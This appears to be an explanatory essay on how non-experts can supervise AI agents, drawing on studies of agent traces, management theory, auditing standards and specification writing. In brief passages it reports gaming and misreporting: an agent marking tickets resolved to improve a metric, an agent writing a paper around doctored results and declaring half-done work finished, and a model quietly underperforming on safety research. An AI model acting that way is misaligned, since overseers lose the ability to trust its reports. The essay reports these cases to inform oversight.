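Many agents display a *trace*, a list of the steps they took with explanations and sometimes screenshots. A supervisor who can't judge the result might hope to judge the steps instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with twelve people and a Microsoft web-browsing agent.

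In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants also found the full trace long, repetitive and hard to return to after a break.

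The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A "specification" left out the steps and listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest tickets. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

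Participants' comments support the result, however. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still go wrong in one of its steps, and a flowchart mostly shows the plan. Experienced professional developers have taken a similar shortcut by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

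For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with links into the full trace. Participants spotted errors faster with this display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary trace. The reported figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted wrong answers, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

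Part of the reason may be that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent said it had met. The researchers placed the ticks by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false. The size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain because there were so few wrong judgments to compare. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

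*AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied people making decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. Written explanations made them more willing to accept good suggestions, but also less likely to reject bad ones. People with no tutoring experience tended to rely on the AI too much, while experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions.

So the office manager should be wary of trusting the payroll just because the agent's account of it makes sense. "Read the timesheets, added up the hours, applied the overtime rate" describes a program that counts overtime by the week and one that counts it by the month equally well. Participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions most, and a line in it reading "overtime counted by the month" would have given the manager something to object to.

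### How much expertise helps, and which kind

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the beginners' figure amounts to two defects fixed in twelve tasks. Even the advanced programmers failed to fix more than two in five defects, and the less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident.

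People who often gave agents long tasks were no better at finding the defects than people who rarely did, and no more thorough. However, a modest benefit from experience could have gone undetected in a sample of 36.

Anthropic studied expertise on a far larger scale, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated the user's expertise at the task in each transcript on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round. Because the rating is specific to the task, a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language counts as a beginner.

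Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from a working grasp of the subject, and deep mastery added little. Expertise also helped people recover from problems. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated failed attempts, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

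Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of their sessions, and people in other jobs in 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because directing people is good practice for directing agents, or because managers are more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for.

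The main weakness of the analysis is that Anthropic could not see whether the work was any good once people used it. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or a message from the user confirming that it worked. The payroll program with the wrong overtime rule could therefore count as a verified success if the manager typed "great, that works". If novices are easier to satisfy, the true gap between them and experts is wider than it looks. On the other hand, a session that goes badly may make the user look like a novice, which would exaggerate the gap. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, subjects and estimated value, but this cannot remove either problem.

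The small gap between occupations still suggests that knowing the problem can matter more than knowing the method. Only one of the twelve programmers who encountered the room-booking defect noticed it. A class scheduler might have spotted it at once, because schedulers deal with back-to-back classes every day and the merged booking would look absurd to them. Nobody has compared the two groups, so this is a guess, but it would explain how accountants and lawyers get working programs from an agent.

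It would also explain why people struggle with AI outside their own field. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at IG, a large British online trading company, in which some employees tried to do other employees' work. The task was to outline and then write an article for the company's website. The participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, the firm's AI tools.

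With AI, everyone's outlines were about equally good. The analysts scored 4.12 out of 5, the marketers 4.18 and the technologists 4.05. On the finished articles, the marketers scored 3.92, almost level with the analysts' 3.96, but the technologists scored only 3.42.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the technologists often made the AI's text worse. They cut passages that sounded like marketing, made articles too short to rank well in search engines, and removed the lines that invited readers to act. They were applying the standards of technical documentation, which were wrong for the job. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". The technologists were presumably comfortable with software, but that did not prevent these mistakes. So a supervisor without the right background can do harm by letting errors through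 or by "correcting" work that was fine.

The experiment involved small groups, one firm, one kind of writing and AI tools from 2024. Better models may well have narrowed the gap since. The firm's own guidelines also defined a good article, which favoured people who already knew the guidelines.

Even highly skilled people can find it hard to tell when a task is beyond an AI's abilities. MIT Sloan describes an earlier experiment, led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, in which workers who used AI on such a task performed 19 percentage points worse on average. The AI's limits were not obvious to them, and have changed a lot since then.

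Knowing the method still helps. *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers*, from BizTechReports, describes an experiment in which Boston Consulting Group had its own consultants use AI to do data science tasks. Those with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than novices, even on tasks that involved no coding. They may have been better at breaking a problem into parts, or at technical work in general. Schwartz needed both kinds of knowledge to catch the errors in his physics calculation.

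### Good results without understanding

Agents can also weaken the understanding that supervisors start with. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered twelve questions about their own code without looking at it, and added new features with only the chatbot to help.

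The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less well. They were better at adding the new features only because they started from better code. Once the researchers accounted for that, they did worse than the other students.

Students with weaker programming skills did as well as stronger ones on the first task when they had the agent, but they scored lower on the questions. An employer who looked only at the finished web pages could not have told which students were able to check the work.

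How the students used the agent seemed to matter. Those who accepted its changes automatically answered 62% of the questions correctly, while those who accepted them one file at a time answered 78% correctly. But the second group had only seven students, and they tended to know more already. They still scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot, so reading code apparently didn't fully substitute for writing it.

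Unlike the participants who missed silent defects, these students had a fair idea of what they lacked. They reported understanding their code less well but preferred the agent anyway because it was quick and easy. "I didn't have to think at all," one said. The study covered one short project and used an older model, GPT-4.1. The students did not know their understanding would be tested, but most people who delegate a task don't expect a test either.

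Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described similar difficulties in factories and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is running it properly. Even highly motivated people can monitor a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls may also compensate for a fault until it is too large to manage, so Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also worried that operators would lose their skills without practice. The operators of the early 1980s could step in when something went wrong because they had once run the plant by hand, but she doubted that the next generation would be able to. Similarly, the firm's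 old bookkeeper would be well qualified to check the agent's payroll, but their successor may never have worked out a payslip.

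## What carries over from managing human specialists

Many people are already responsible for work they could not do. Company directors sign accounts they could not have prepared, and hospital administrators employ surgeons. If their methods also work for agents, an office manager who has never worked out a payslip can use them to manage an agent that does payroll.

In a May 2025 talk, *Vibe coding in prod*, Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, argued that the methods do work. *Vibe coding* means letting an AI write software and forgetting that the code exists, and "prod" (production) means software that people rely on. Schluntz advised forgetting the code but still paying attention to the product.

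Schluntz gave three examples of managers who check work they don't fully understand. A chief technology officer can write *acceptance tests*, which check whether a finished system does what it should, for an expert whose methods the officer doesn't understand. A product manager can try out a feature without reading its code. A chief executive who knows little accounting can gain confidence in an accountant's whole financial model by spot-checking the facts and slices of data they do understand. Schluntz called the underlying problem "as old as civilization". He thought it felt new to software engineers only because they were used to understanding everything they built.

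Each of these managers checks something they understand instead of the work itself, but some of these checks are more reliable than others. An acceptance test is reliable for the behaviour it covers. A product manager finds faults only in what they happen to try. The chief executive has to assume that the figures they didn't check are about as accurate as the ones they did. This is often reasonable with an accountant but riskier with an agent, whose abilities vary more from task to task.

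### The 22,000-line change

In Schluntz's main example, Claude wrote most of a 22,000-line change to the code Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. Reading all of it at 500 lines an hour would have taken more than a working week.

People spent days working out the requirements, deciding what the system should be and guiding Claude. Schluntz compares this to briefing a new employee, who would struggle if told only to implement a feature. Even for ordinary features, he often spends 15 or 20 minutes gathering guidance before asking for one. He has the agent search the code, and together they work out which files to change and which existing patterns to follow.

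The team put most of the change in *leaf nodes*, the parts of a program that nothing else depends on. People closely reviewed the parts they expected to build on later. For the rest, they relied on tests. They ran stress tests for stability, and they had designed the system so that a person could easily check its inputs and outputs.

They favoured leaf nodes because of *technical debt*, the shortcuts and tangled design that do no harm today but make software hard to change later. A program full of technical debt can pass every acceptance test, and Schluntz knows of no good way to detect it except to have an expert read the code. In a leaf node, it doesn't affect the rest of the program. The layout of the payslips in the payroll program is a leaf node, so if the agent builds it clumsily, someone can replace it in an afternoon. The table of hours worked is not a leaf node, because overtime,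 tax and holiday pay all depend on it.

The new system also ran entirely offline, so the team was confident that it created no security problems. That mattered because, as Bai and colleagues found, insecure code often passes its tests.

This is a single success story from an employee of the company that sells the agent. The people involved could also have read any line they chose, and unlike the office manager, they knew which parts of the program were leaf nodes. Schluntz said that people with no technical background should not try to build a business this way, because a supervisor has to know enough to ask the right questions and recognize what is dangerous. His example is therefore better evidence about supervisors who lack time than about those who lack expertise.

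### Checking results or checking the process

Management researchers have studied when checking results is enough. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes a parts distributor whose 22 purchasing employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Its warehouses needed about 1,400 people, 150 of them managers. The buyers could get prices from three or four manufacturers and compare them without knowing how the parts were made. The warehouse foremen had no comparable offers to judge by, so they had to watch people work.

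Ouchi argued that a manager can monitor only what workers do and what results from it. A manager can control work by its output only if they can measure the result, and by behaviour only if they know which steps lead to a good result. He gave an example of each combination of these two conditions, and the table adds a comparable task for an agent.

| Can the supervisor measure the result? | Does the supervisor know the right steps? | What to check | Ouchi's example | Agent task |
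|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | The Apollo moon programme | Moving accounts to a new system by a set procedure, with totals that must match |
| Yes | No | Output | A fashion boutique | Writing a payroll program, with last month's payslips for comparison |
| No | Yes | Behaviour | A tin-can factory | Sorting thousands of documents by written criteria |
| No | No | Neither is reliable | A research laboratory | Open-ended research |

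Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique owner can measure each buyer's sales, profits and leftover stock. In a tin-can factory, a manager who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows that good cans are coming out. The Apollo programme could have checked either results or steps, but it had hundreds of controllers watch every step because one failure would have done too much harm. If an agent can send wages to the bank, the office manager should likewise check each payment before it is sent, even though a wrong one would show up later.

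The same task can belong in different rows for different supervisors. Schwartz knew which steps his physics calculation required, but most people wouldn't know the steps or what a correct answer looked like. Supervisors can also move a task to an easier row. The office manager does this by finding last month's payslips, and Schluntz's team did it by designing a system whose inputs and outputs people could check.

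A poor measure of results can be worse than none. Ouchi warned that when managers rely on imprecise measurements, they tend to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour. In a recent example, an agent marked support requests as resolved to improve its resolution time.

Ouchi thought companies had to rely on shared values to control work in research laboratories. They hire a few people whose long professional training has taught them to care about the right things, then reinforce those values through customs such as seminars and publication. He called this *clan* control. People who work together must "either be able to trust each other or to closely monitor each other", and clan control depends on trust.

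Clan control is hard to reproduce with agents. It needs a stable group because people absorb values slowly, but companies replace their models every few months. The supervisor also has little say in the model's values, which the developer shapes. OpenAI found that one of its models quietly did less work on safety research, which is a good reason not to assume that an agent shares its supervisor's aims.

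Monitoring behaviour is easier with agents than with people in one respect. Ouchi noted that close monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, and that people who feel this way do only what they must and so need even more supervision. A supervisor can inspect every command an agent runs without provoking this reaction, but still needs the time to do it and the knowledge to recognise a bad command.

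### How closely to supervise

Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, argued in *High Output Management* (1983) that how closely a manager should supervise someone depends on the person's *task-relevant maturity*, meaning their experience, training and readiness to take responsibility for a particular task. A manager should tell someone new to a task what to do, when and how. As the person gains experience, the manager should give fewer orders and discuss the work more. With a very experienced person, the manager need only agree on the objectives and keep monitoring. Grove wrote that "delegation without follow-through is abdication", so he thought monitoring should never stop altogether.

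Intel once moved an outstanding sales manager to a factory unit of similar size, and the manager's performance fell. Grove wrote that the company should have expected this, but had confused general competence with experience of the task. Supervisors can easily make the same mistake with agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, do far better at monitoring training runs than at some complex coding tasks. A supervisor should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of task, including how many results they checked and how many were wrong. They should also supervise closely again when the model or the job changes.

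Two more of Grove's points carry over well. He advised managers to review rough drafts, before anyone has polished work with a basic flaw. Checking the table of overtime hours before the agent calculates any pay serves this purpose. He also observed that managers tend to avoid the middle course, and thought this was because they want either to make all the decisions or to be left alone. A supervisor who requires approval for every command on Monday and for none by Friday has probably not based the change on the agent's record.

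Other parts of Grove's advice assume a manager who knows the work. The office manager can't tell an inexperienced agent *how* to write a payroll program. Grove also recommended that managers delegate the tasks they know best, because those are the easiest to monitor, but people often turn to agents for work they know little about.

He also described how Intel managers handled requests for expensive equipment. They asked specific questions and approved the request if the answers were convincing. Such questions can expose a person who has not thought the matter through, but they are a weaker test of an agent, which can give a fluent answer either way, as Schwartz's did when he asked it to verify its formulas. It is safer to ask for something the supervisor can check, such as a worked example or the source of a figure.

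### The auditor's procedure for using an expert

Auditors have a written procedure for relying on work they could not do. A company's accounts may include the value of an office building, the size of an oil field or the cost of future pensions, and few auditors can estimate these themselves. International Standard on Auditing 620 sets out how they should use an expert who can. The UK edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (Financial Reporting Council, 2019), makes the auditor solely responsible for the audit opinion, whatever the expert contributed.

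The auditor first assesses the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence has to match the question, since an actuary who specializes in property insurance may know little about pensions. Capabilities include the time and resources to do the job. Financial interests, personal relationships or reviewing their own work can make experts less objective. If the expert played a significant part in preparing the figures, there may be no adequate safeguard.

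This step recently became stricter. Auditors may not use an expert's work if they conclude that the expert lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity, according to the *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) from the IAASB, the international board that writes the standard. The old text only implied this. The new rule applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

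The auditor must then learn enough about the expert's field to define the job and judge whether the work is adequate. This includes finding out which methods and assumptions are normal there. The auditor and the expert agree on the scope of the work, the form of the report and who will test the data.

When the work arrives, the auditor examines three things:

- **Findings:** Are they reasonable, and do they fit the other evidence? Did the expert attach any reservations?
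- **Assumptions and methods:** Do people in the field generally accept them, and do they suit this case?
- **Source data:** Where did the data come from, and are they relevant, complete and accurate?

An auditor can check an expert's work by repeating calculations, looking up published figures, asking third parties to confirm facts or consulting a second expert. If the work is inadequate, the auditor asks the expert for more or finds other evidence. If that fails, the auditor may have to state in the audit report that the evidence was insufficient.

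The office manager could apply much of this to the payroll. Without reading any code, the manager could ask for a list of assumptions, which could expose the monthly overtime rule, and ask about the source data, which could reveal that the program uses last year's tax tables.

But the agent's list might not match what the program does. To check, the manager can invent an employee who works 50 hours one week and 30 the next, and see whether the program pays ten hours of overtime.

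The first step is harder to apply to an agent. Auditors learn about an expert from previous work, qualifications, professional memberships and publications. An agent's manager has its earlier work on the same task and published test results, which mostly come from tasks that are easy to check. Auditors would also treat an agent's review of its own program as a threat to objectivity.

ISA 620 covers only people and organizations, so it does not bind the office manager. Still, the new rule is useful to adopt. If an agent has a poor record on a task, the manager should not accept its next result just because it looks plausible.

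### The case for expert bosses

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, doubts that general managers can lead experts well. In *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (2012), she argues that organizations perform best when their leaders are outstanding at the organization's main work. She proposes that a leader should be at least as good at that work as the best staff.

Her evidence comes from several fields. In one of her studies, American hospitals run by doctors scored about 25% higher on quality than the average hospital. Universities led by better scholars performed better some years later. Brilliant basketball players tended to become more successful coaches. Goodall and Pogrebna (2014), in *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment*, studied Formula One over time and found that the most successful team leaders were more likely to have started out as racing drivers than as managers, mechanics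 or engineers. Goodall also cites a 1967 study of scientists by Andrews and Farris, in which a leader's technical ability predicted researchers' creative performance better than the leader's skill at motivating people did.

These are correlations, and the best hospitals may find it easier to attract doctors who want to run them. The university research is stronger on this point because it compared leaders' scholarship with later results, but a university that is already improving may also attract better scholars as leaders.

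Expert leaders may also help in ways that don't matter to agents. *Do Expert Clinicians Make the Best Managers?* (Bäker and Goodall, 2021) surveyed about 3,000 hospital doctors in Denmark, Australia and Switzerland. Those who thought their manager was a distinguished clinician were more satisfied with their jobs and less likely to think of leaving. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2016) found that a boss's technical competence was the strongest single predictor of a worker's job satisfaction. These findings don't measure whether expert bosses catch more mistakes.

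One part of Goodall's argument does apply to agents. Drawing on earlier research, she writes that only people who share a creative worker's skills can evaluate the worker's ideas. The chief executive in Schluntz's example can check some of the accountant's figures, but would struggle to say whether a different financial model would have been better. Schluntz similarly concedes that only an expert can detect technical debt.

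Goodall's demand that leaders be as good as their best staff goes further than the evidence on agents supports. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, most of the benefit came from a working grasp of the task, and managers did no worse than software engineers. But that analysis counted a session as a success only when there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Goodall's argument is more persuasive when good work produces no such evidence, as in Ouchi's research laboratory. The supervisor may then need to hire an expert or leave the task alone.

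### Reputation, memory and admitting ignorance

Some experienced engineering managers reject the comparison between agents and staff. They argue that leading people is hard mainly because of careers, motivation, trust built over years and power over someone's livelihood, none of which arises with agents. They think the supervisor is more like a principal engineer, a senior specialist who sets direction for colleagues and reviews their work without being their boss. This describes Schluntz's team well but helps the office manager less, because a principal engineer, unlike the office manager, can judge the work.

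Even the impersonal parts of management depend on things agents lack. An accountant who signs false accounts may lose clients, a licence or a lawsuit, and managers rely on this when they take a professional's word. An agent has nothing comparable to lose. The manager therefore has to limit the damage a mistake can do, as Schluntz's team did by using leaf nodes and keeping the system offline. Where a mistake could still do serious damage, the manager can pay a professional to check that part and take responsibility for it. For the payroll, this might mean paying an accountant for an hour to check the tax rules.

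Managers also expect specialists to remember corrections. A bookkeeper who learns in March that the firm counts overtime by the week will still know it in April, but an agent will have the rule only if it is in the notes the harness gives it. The manager should write down each correction and turn it into a test. For example, the manager can run the invented employee with the 50-hour week through the program every month.

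Schluntz saves his agent's plan in a document before he clears the session's history. This can reduce 100,000 *tokens* of history, the small pieces of text a model processes, to a few thousand. The supervisor should read this document carefully, because the agent may lose anything it omits.

Human specialists can often explain years later why they built something the way they did. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2025), Kelly pointed out that whoever wrote the code, someone must still run the system, investigate its failures and understand it well enough to repair it. The office manager should keep a record of why the agent made its main choices and decide before payday whom to call if the program breaks.

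A good specialist will also say when a job is beyond them. Auditors can have an outside expert agree in writing to use all their relevant knowledge, or to tell the auditor if they don't. Agents are less dependable about this. Most of the models in Mehta's experiment nearly always submitted a patch, whether or not it fixed the bug. The manager should tell the agent that "no change needed" and "I could not do this" are acceptable answers.

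### Speed, unfamiliar errors and identical copies

A human specialist usually works slowly enough for the manager to check the work. Grove recommended spending about half a day a week on each subordinate, and having six to eight of them. An agent can produce more in an afternoon than its supervisor could check in that half day. At Spotify, AI now writes 73% of proposed code changes, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with one of the company's executives. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that one agent accounts for 65% of that team's product engineering changes. These figures measure volume, not quality. A supervisor who wants to keep up has to limit the agent's work to what they have time to check.

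Grove recommended checking details at random when there is too much work to review in full. This suits a clerk who makes occasional slips, but a program makes the same mistake in every case of the same kind. If one of forty payslips is wrong, a random check of five has only a one in eight chance of finding it. The manager would do better to choose one employee of each kind, such as someone with uneven weeks, someone who joined mid-month and someone on unpaid leave, and work out their pay by hand.

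Managers can judge much of a person's work from a few signs of quality. A careful report usually comes from a careful worker, and someone who understands difficult tax rules can normally add up a column of figures. Both inferences are unreliable with agents. Schwartz's agent wrote a professional-looking paper around doctored results, and it could do advanced physics but declared a stage finished when it was half done. The chief executive's spot checks are less informative here, because one correct section is weaker evidence that the next is correct. The supervisor has to check directly any part where a mistake would have serious consequences.

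A manager who doubts one specialist can ask another, as auditors do when an expert's findings conflict with other evidence. A second opinion is useful because the second person has different training or looks at different evidence. Copies of one agent offer neither advantage, and even different models often failed on the same tasks in Mehta's experiment. The old bookkeeper's payslips are a more independent check than a second copy or a different model, because the bookkeeper knew the firm's contracts and never had to interpret "pay overtime at time and a half".

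## Writing the specification and dividing the work into milestones

An agent has only its instructions and the files it can read, so the office manager has to supply everything the old bookkeeper knew about the firm, including rules that nobody has written down.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing information matters in *SWE-Clar*. They based 100 tasks on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave agents an incomplete version of the client's request. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of the tasks when it could ask no questions, 49% when it could question a simulated client before starting, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the beginning. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, passed 67% after asking questions.

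These agents had instructions to ask about important details, and a supervisor should give the same instruction. Having the agent explain the requirements back also helps. The models wrongly explained about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. However, a real supervisor often won't know every answer, as the simulated client did.

### What to write down

A template helps if it asks for the right things. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write a small program with ChatGPT. One group wrote no specification. A second filled in a short template that asked for the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria. A third filled in a longer one that also asked for *invariants* (things that must always be true), things the program must never do, unusual cases, and rules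 for choosing between equally valid answers.

The programs failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 hidden tests with no specification, 19.7 with the short template and 11.4 with the long one. For the payroll, an invariant might be that every hour on a timesheet appears on exactly one payslip, and a prohibition might be that the program must never pay someone who has left the firm.

The long template also made people more cautious. Those without a specification overestimated their program's score by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated theirs by 22. But only one of the 24 programs in the long-template group passed every test. The difference in failures between the groups was clear in a simple comparison but not in a stricter analysis. The study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. All the participants had taken a course on writing requirements, so the office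 manager would probably find the long template harder to fill in than they did.

### Letting the agent conduct the interview

The manager may not know which unusual cases a payroll program has to handle. In Scalable Interactive Oversight, the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in February 2026, a model works out which decisions a job involves, and the user only has to make them. One of their examples is a Spanish-language news website for readers in Peru and elsewhere in Latin America:

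1. The user describes the website in a few sentences. The model turns this into a tree of decisions with five main branches: the product overview, core functions, business rules, user experience, and general requirements such as speed and security. The branches divide until each end point covers one subject, such as the site's position in the market.
2. The model takes the end points in turn and asks closed questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options. Here, the user ranked professionals as the most important readers, then general readers, then young activists, and gave this answer a confidence of 0.8. Users can also reply "don't care", which tells the model to skip the subject or try another angle, or "don't know", which tells it to explain the question more simply.
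3. The model summarizes the answers, adds them to a running record of the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. After this user had chosen data-driven reporting for professionals, the model dropped a planned discussion of market analysis.
4. When no end points remain, the model writes a requirements document from the record, and a coding agent can build the website from it.

In a payroll interview, one question might be whether overtime starts after 40 hours in a week or after some monthly total.

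To test the method, Zhou and colleagues had a model write requirements documents for 37 real websites, with each document representing what a user wanted. A second model played the user, and a third judged what share of the original requirements appeared in the document the method produced.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
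| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554 with the decision tree. That is the most favourable comparison available, because free conversation with Gemini did worse than asking no questions at all. Compared with the coding tools, the decision tree improved the score by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. Even the best documents missed about a third of the requirements.

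The scores mostly rate documents, not finished products. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 built websites from the documents, and the share of requirements the websites met rose from 0.338 to 0.656. The same model scored the websites, but human judges also preferred the new method's results among the sites that worked. None of the scores penalizes features the user didn't want, so a longer document can score higher without better matching what the user wants.

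A bigger limitation is that nearly all the users were simulated. The simulated user could consult the original document, so it always had a settled intention to draw on. Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases. The scores rose as this person answered more questions. But in one case, which involved a tool for monitoring how quickly websites load, the person answered "recommended" to two of three questions, and the resulting document left out two ways of using the tool that the original required. When a user accepts a recommendation they don't understand, the model's guess enters the specification with the user's approval.

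Zhou and colleagues also warn that the running record can amplify an early misunderstanding, and they do not intend the method for safety-critical work.

### Checking the specification

People who delegate the whole specification have even less control over it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student software projects, found six in which agents had submitted every specification. One student's entire request was "you can write the spec".

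*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Tests and other concrete examples can make this easier to judge. The office manager might approve a sentence about "hours above the standard threshold" without noticing a problem, but would notice if the agent said that someone who works 50 hours one week and 30 the next would get no overtime.

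*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests giving the specification to two independent models and comparing how their programs behave. If one program prints a payslip for $3,300 and the other prints one for $3,200 for the same hours, the manager has found an ambiguity without reading any code. Agreement between the programs is weaker evidence that the specification is clear, because both models can misread it in the same way.

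*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* also recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, so that a person can read it in one sitting. This roughly matches the results of *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which agents given a series of software tasks did best with specifications of about 500 to 1,500 words. Shorter ones left the agents to search for context, and longer ones usually came with more work.

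If a supervisor has time to write only a sentence or two, *RealSWE* (2026) recommends describing the desired behaviour when requesting a repair and explaining the reason for the feature when requesting a new one.

### Why experienced supervisors plan so much

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of machines such as autopilots into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues studied how well these stages fit coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers then drew diagrams of how they worked.

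Park and colleagues identified seven stages. The developer *plans* the job, then *monitors* the agent or *waits* and does something else. The developer then *reviews* the result. If something is wrong, the developer *teaches* the agent by sending corrections or makes a *manual fix*. Finally, the developer may *update assets*, such as the instruction files that the agent will read next time. Sheridan's supervisor first made a plan and then translated it into commands, but these developers wrote plans that the agent could act on directly. The office manager can do all of this except the manual fix, so a good plan is more valuable.

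The researchers then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads about coding agents from May to August 2026. Developers in these threads described focusing on planning so that agents could work longer without supervision and need fewer corrections. This fits Anthropic's finding that people make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions. Some developers had the agent question them until it understood the task. Others listed what the agent must not do, or defined in one line when the job was done: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes."

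These are developers' own accounts, and nobody measured how long they spent planning or whether it improved the results. In the first 30 threads, the researchers marked more passages about reviewing (366) than about planning (204). One of the 19 developers observed that some gaps between a plan and what its author wanted show up only at the review.

### What makes a good milestone

Milestones allow some of that review to happen earlier. A good milestone gives the supervisor a result they can observe, such as the hours worked on each day, rather than a statement that the forecasting model is finished. In *StructAgent* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, a milestone counts only if the checking model quotes concrete, current evidence that every condition holds. The checker also has to judge the work against the original task, because an agent can satisfy a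 milestone's name without doing what the task required.

The supervisor should write the acceptance condition before the work starts, when there is no finished-looking result to tempt them into lowering the standard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a task that required an agent to build the database program SQLite with a measuring tool switched on and make it available from the command line. A standard agent did much of the work but missed a necessary condition. The paper's harness turned the request into a written list of conditions and checked some of them in each round before the work could advance.

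It should also be easy to return to an earlier milestone. The system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) saves the agent's workspace and notes whenever a milestone passes its check, so if the next stage fails, only the work from that stage is lost. An office manager can get much the same protection by having the agent save a dated copy of its work each time.

The order of the milestones matters too. If the whole job depends on an assumption that might be false, the supervisor should test it before the agent builds anything on it.

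### A worked example

The office manager now wants to know how many temporary workers to book each week. The firm's own staff supply about 1,600 hours a week, and in some weeks the work takes more. The manager has three years of timesheets and a list of orders, but knows nothing about forecasting.

The agent first interviews the manager. They agree that one temporary worker supplies 40 hours a week, that the firm closes for two weeks in August, and that "the records cannot support a forecast" is an acceptable answer. The manager then puts the timesheets for the two most recent quarters in a folder the agent cannot open.

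| Milestone | Evidence | Acceptance condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hours worked on each day | A table, with a list of gaps | Monthly totals match the hours the firm paid for, and the August closure shows zero | The agent rereads the timesheets |
| 2. Rough forecast of a past quarter | Forecasts for 13 weeks whose timesheets the agent has not seen | The average miss is under 80 hours a week, and smaller than if the manager had used last year's figures | The manager can stop after a day's work |
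| 3. Full forecast | The same test on the second hidden quarter, then figures for next quarter with a list of assumptions | The average miss is still under 80 hours, and known large orders affect the right weeks | The agent returns to the saved copy from milestone 2 |
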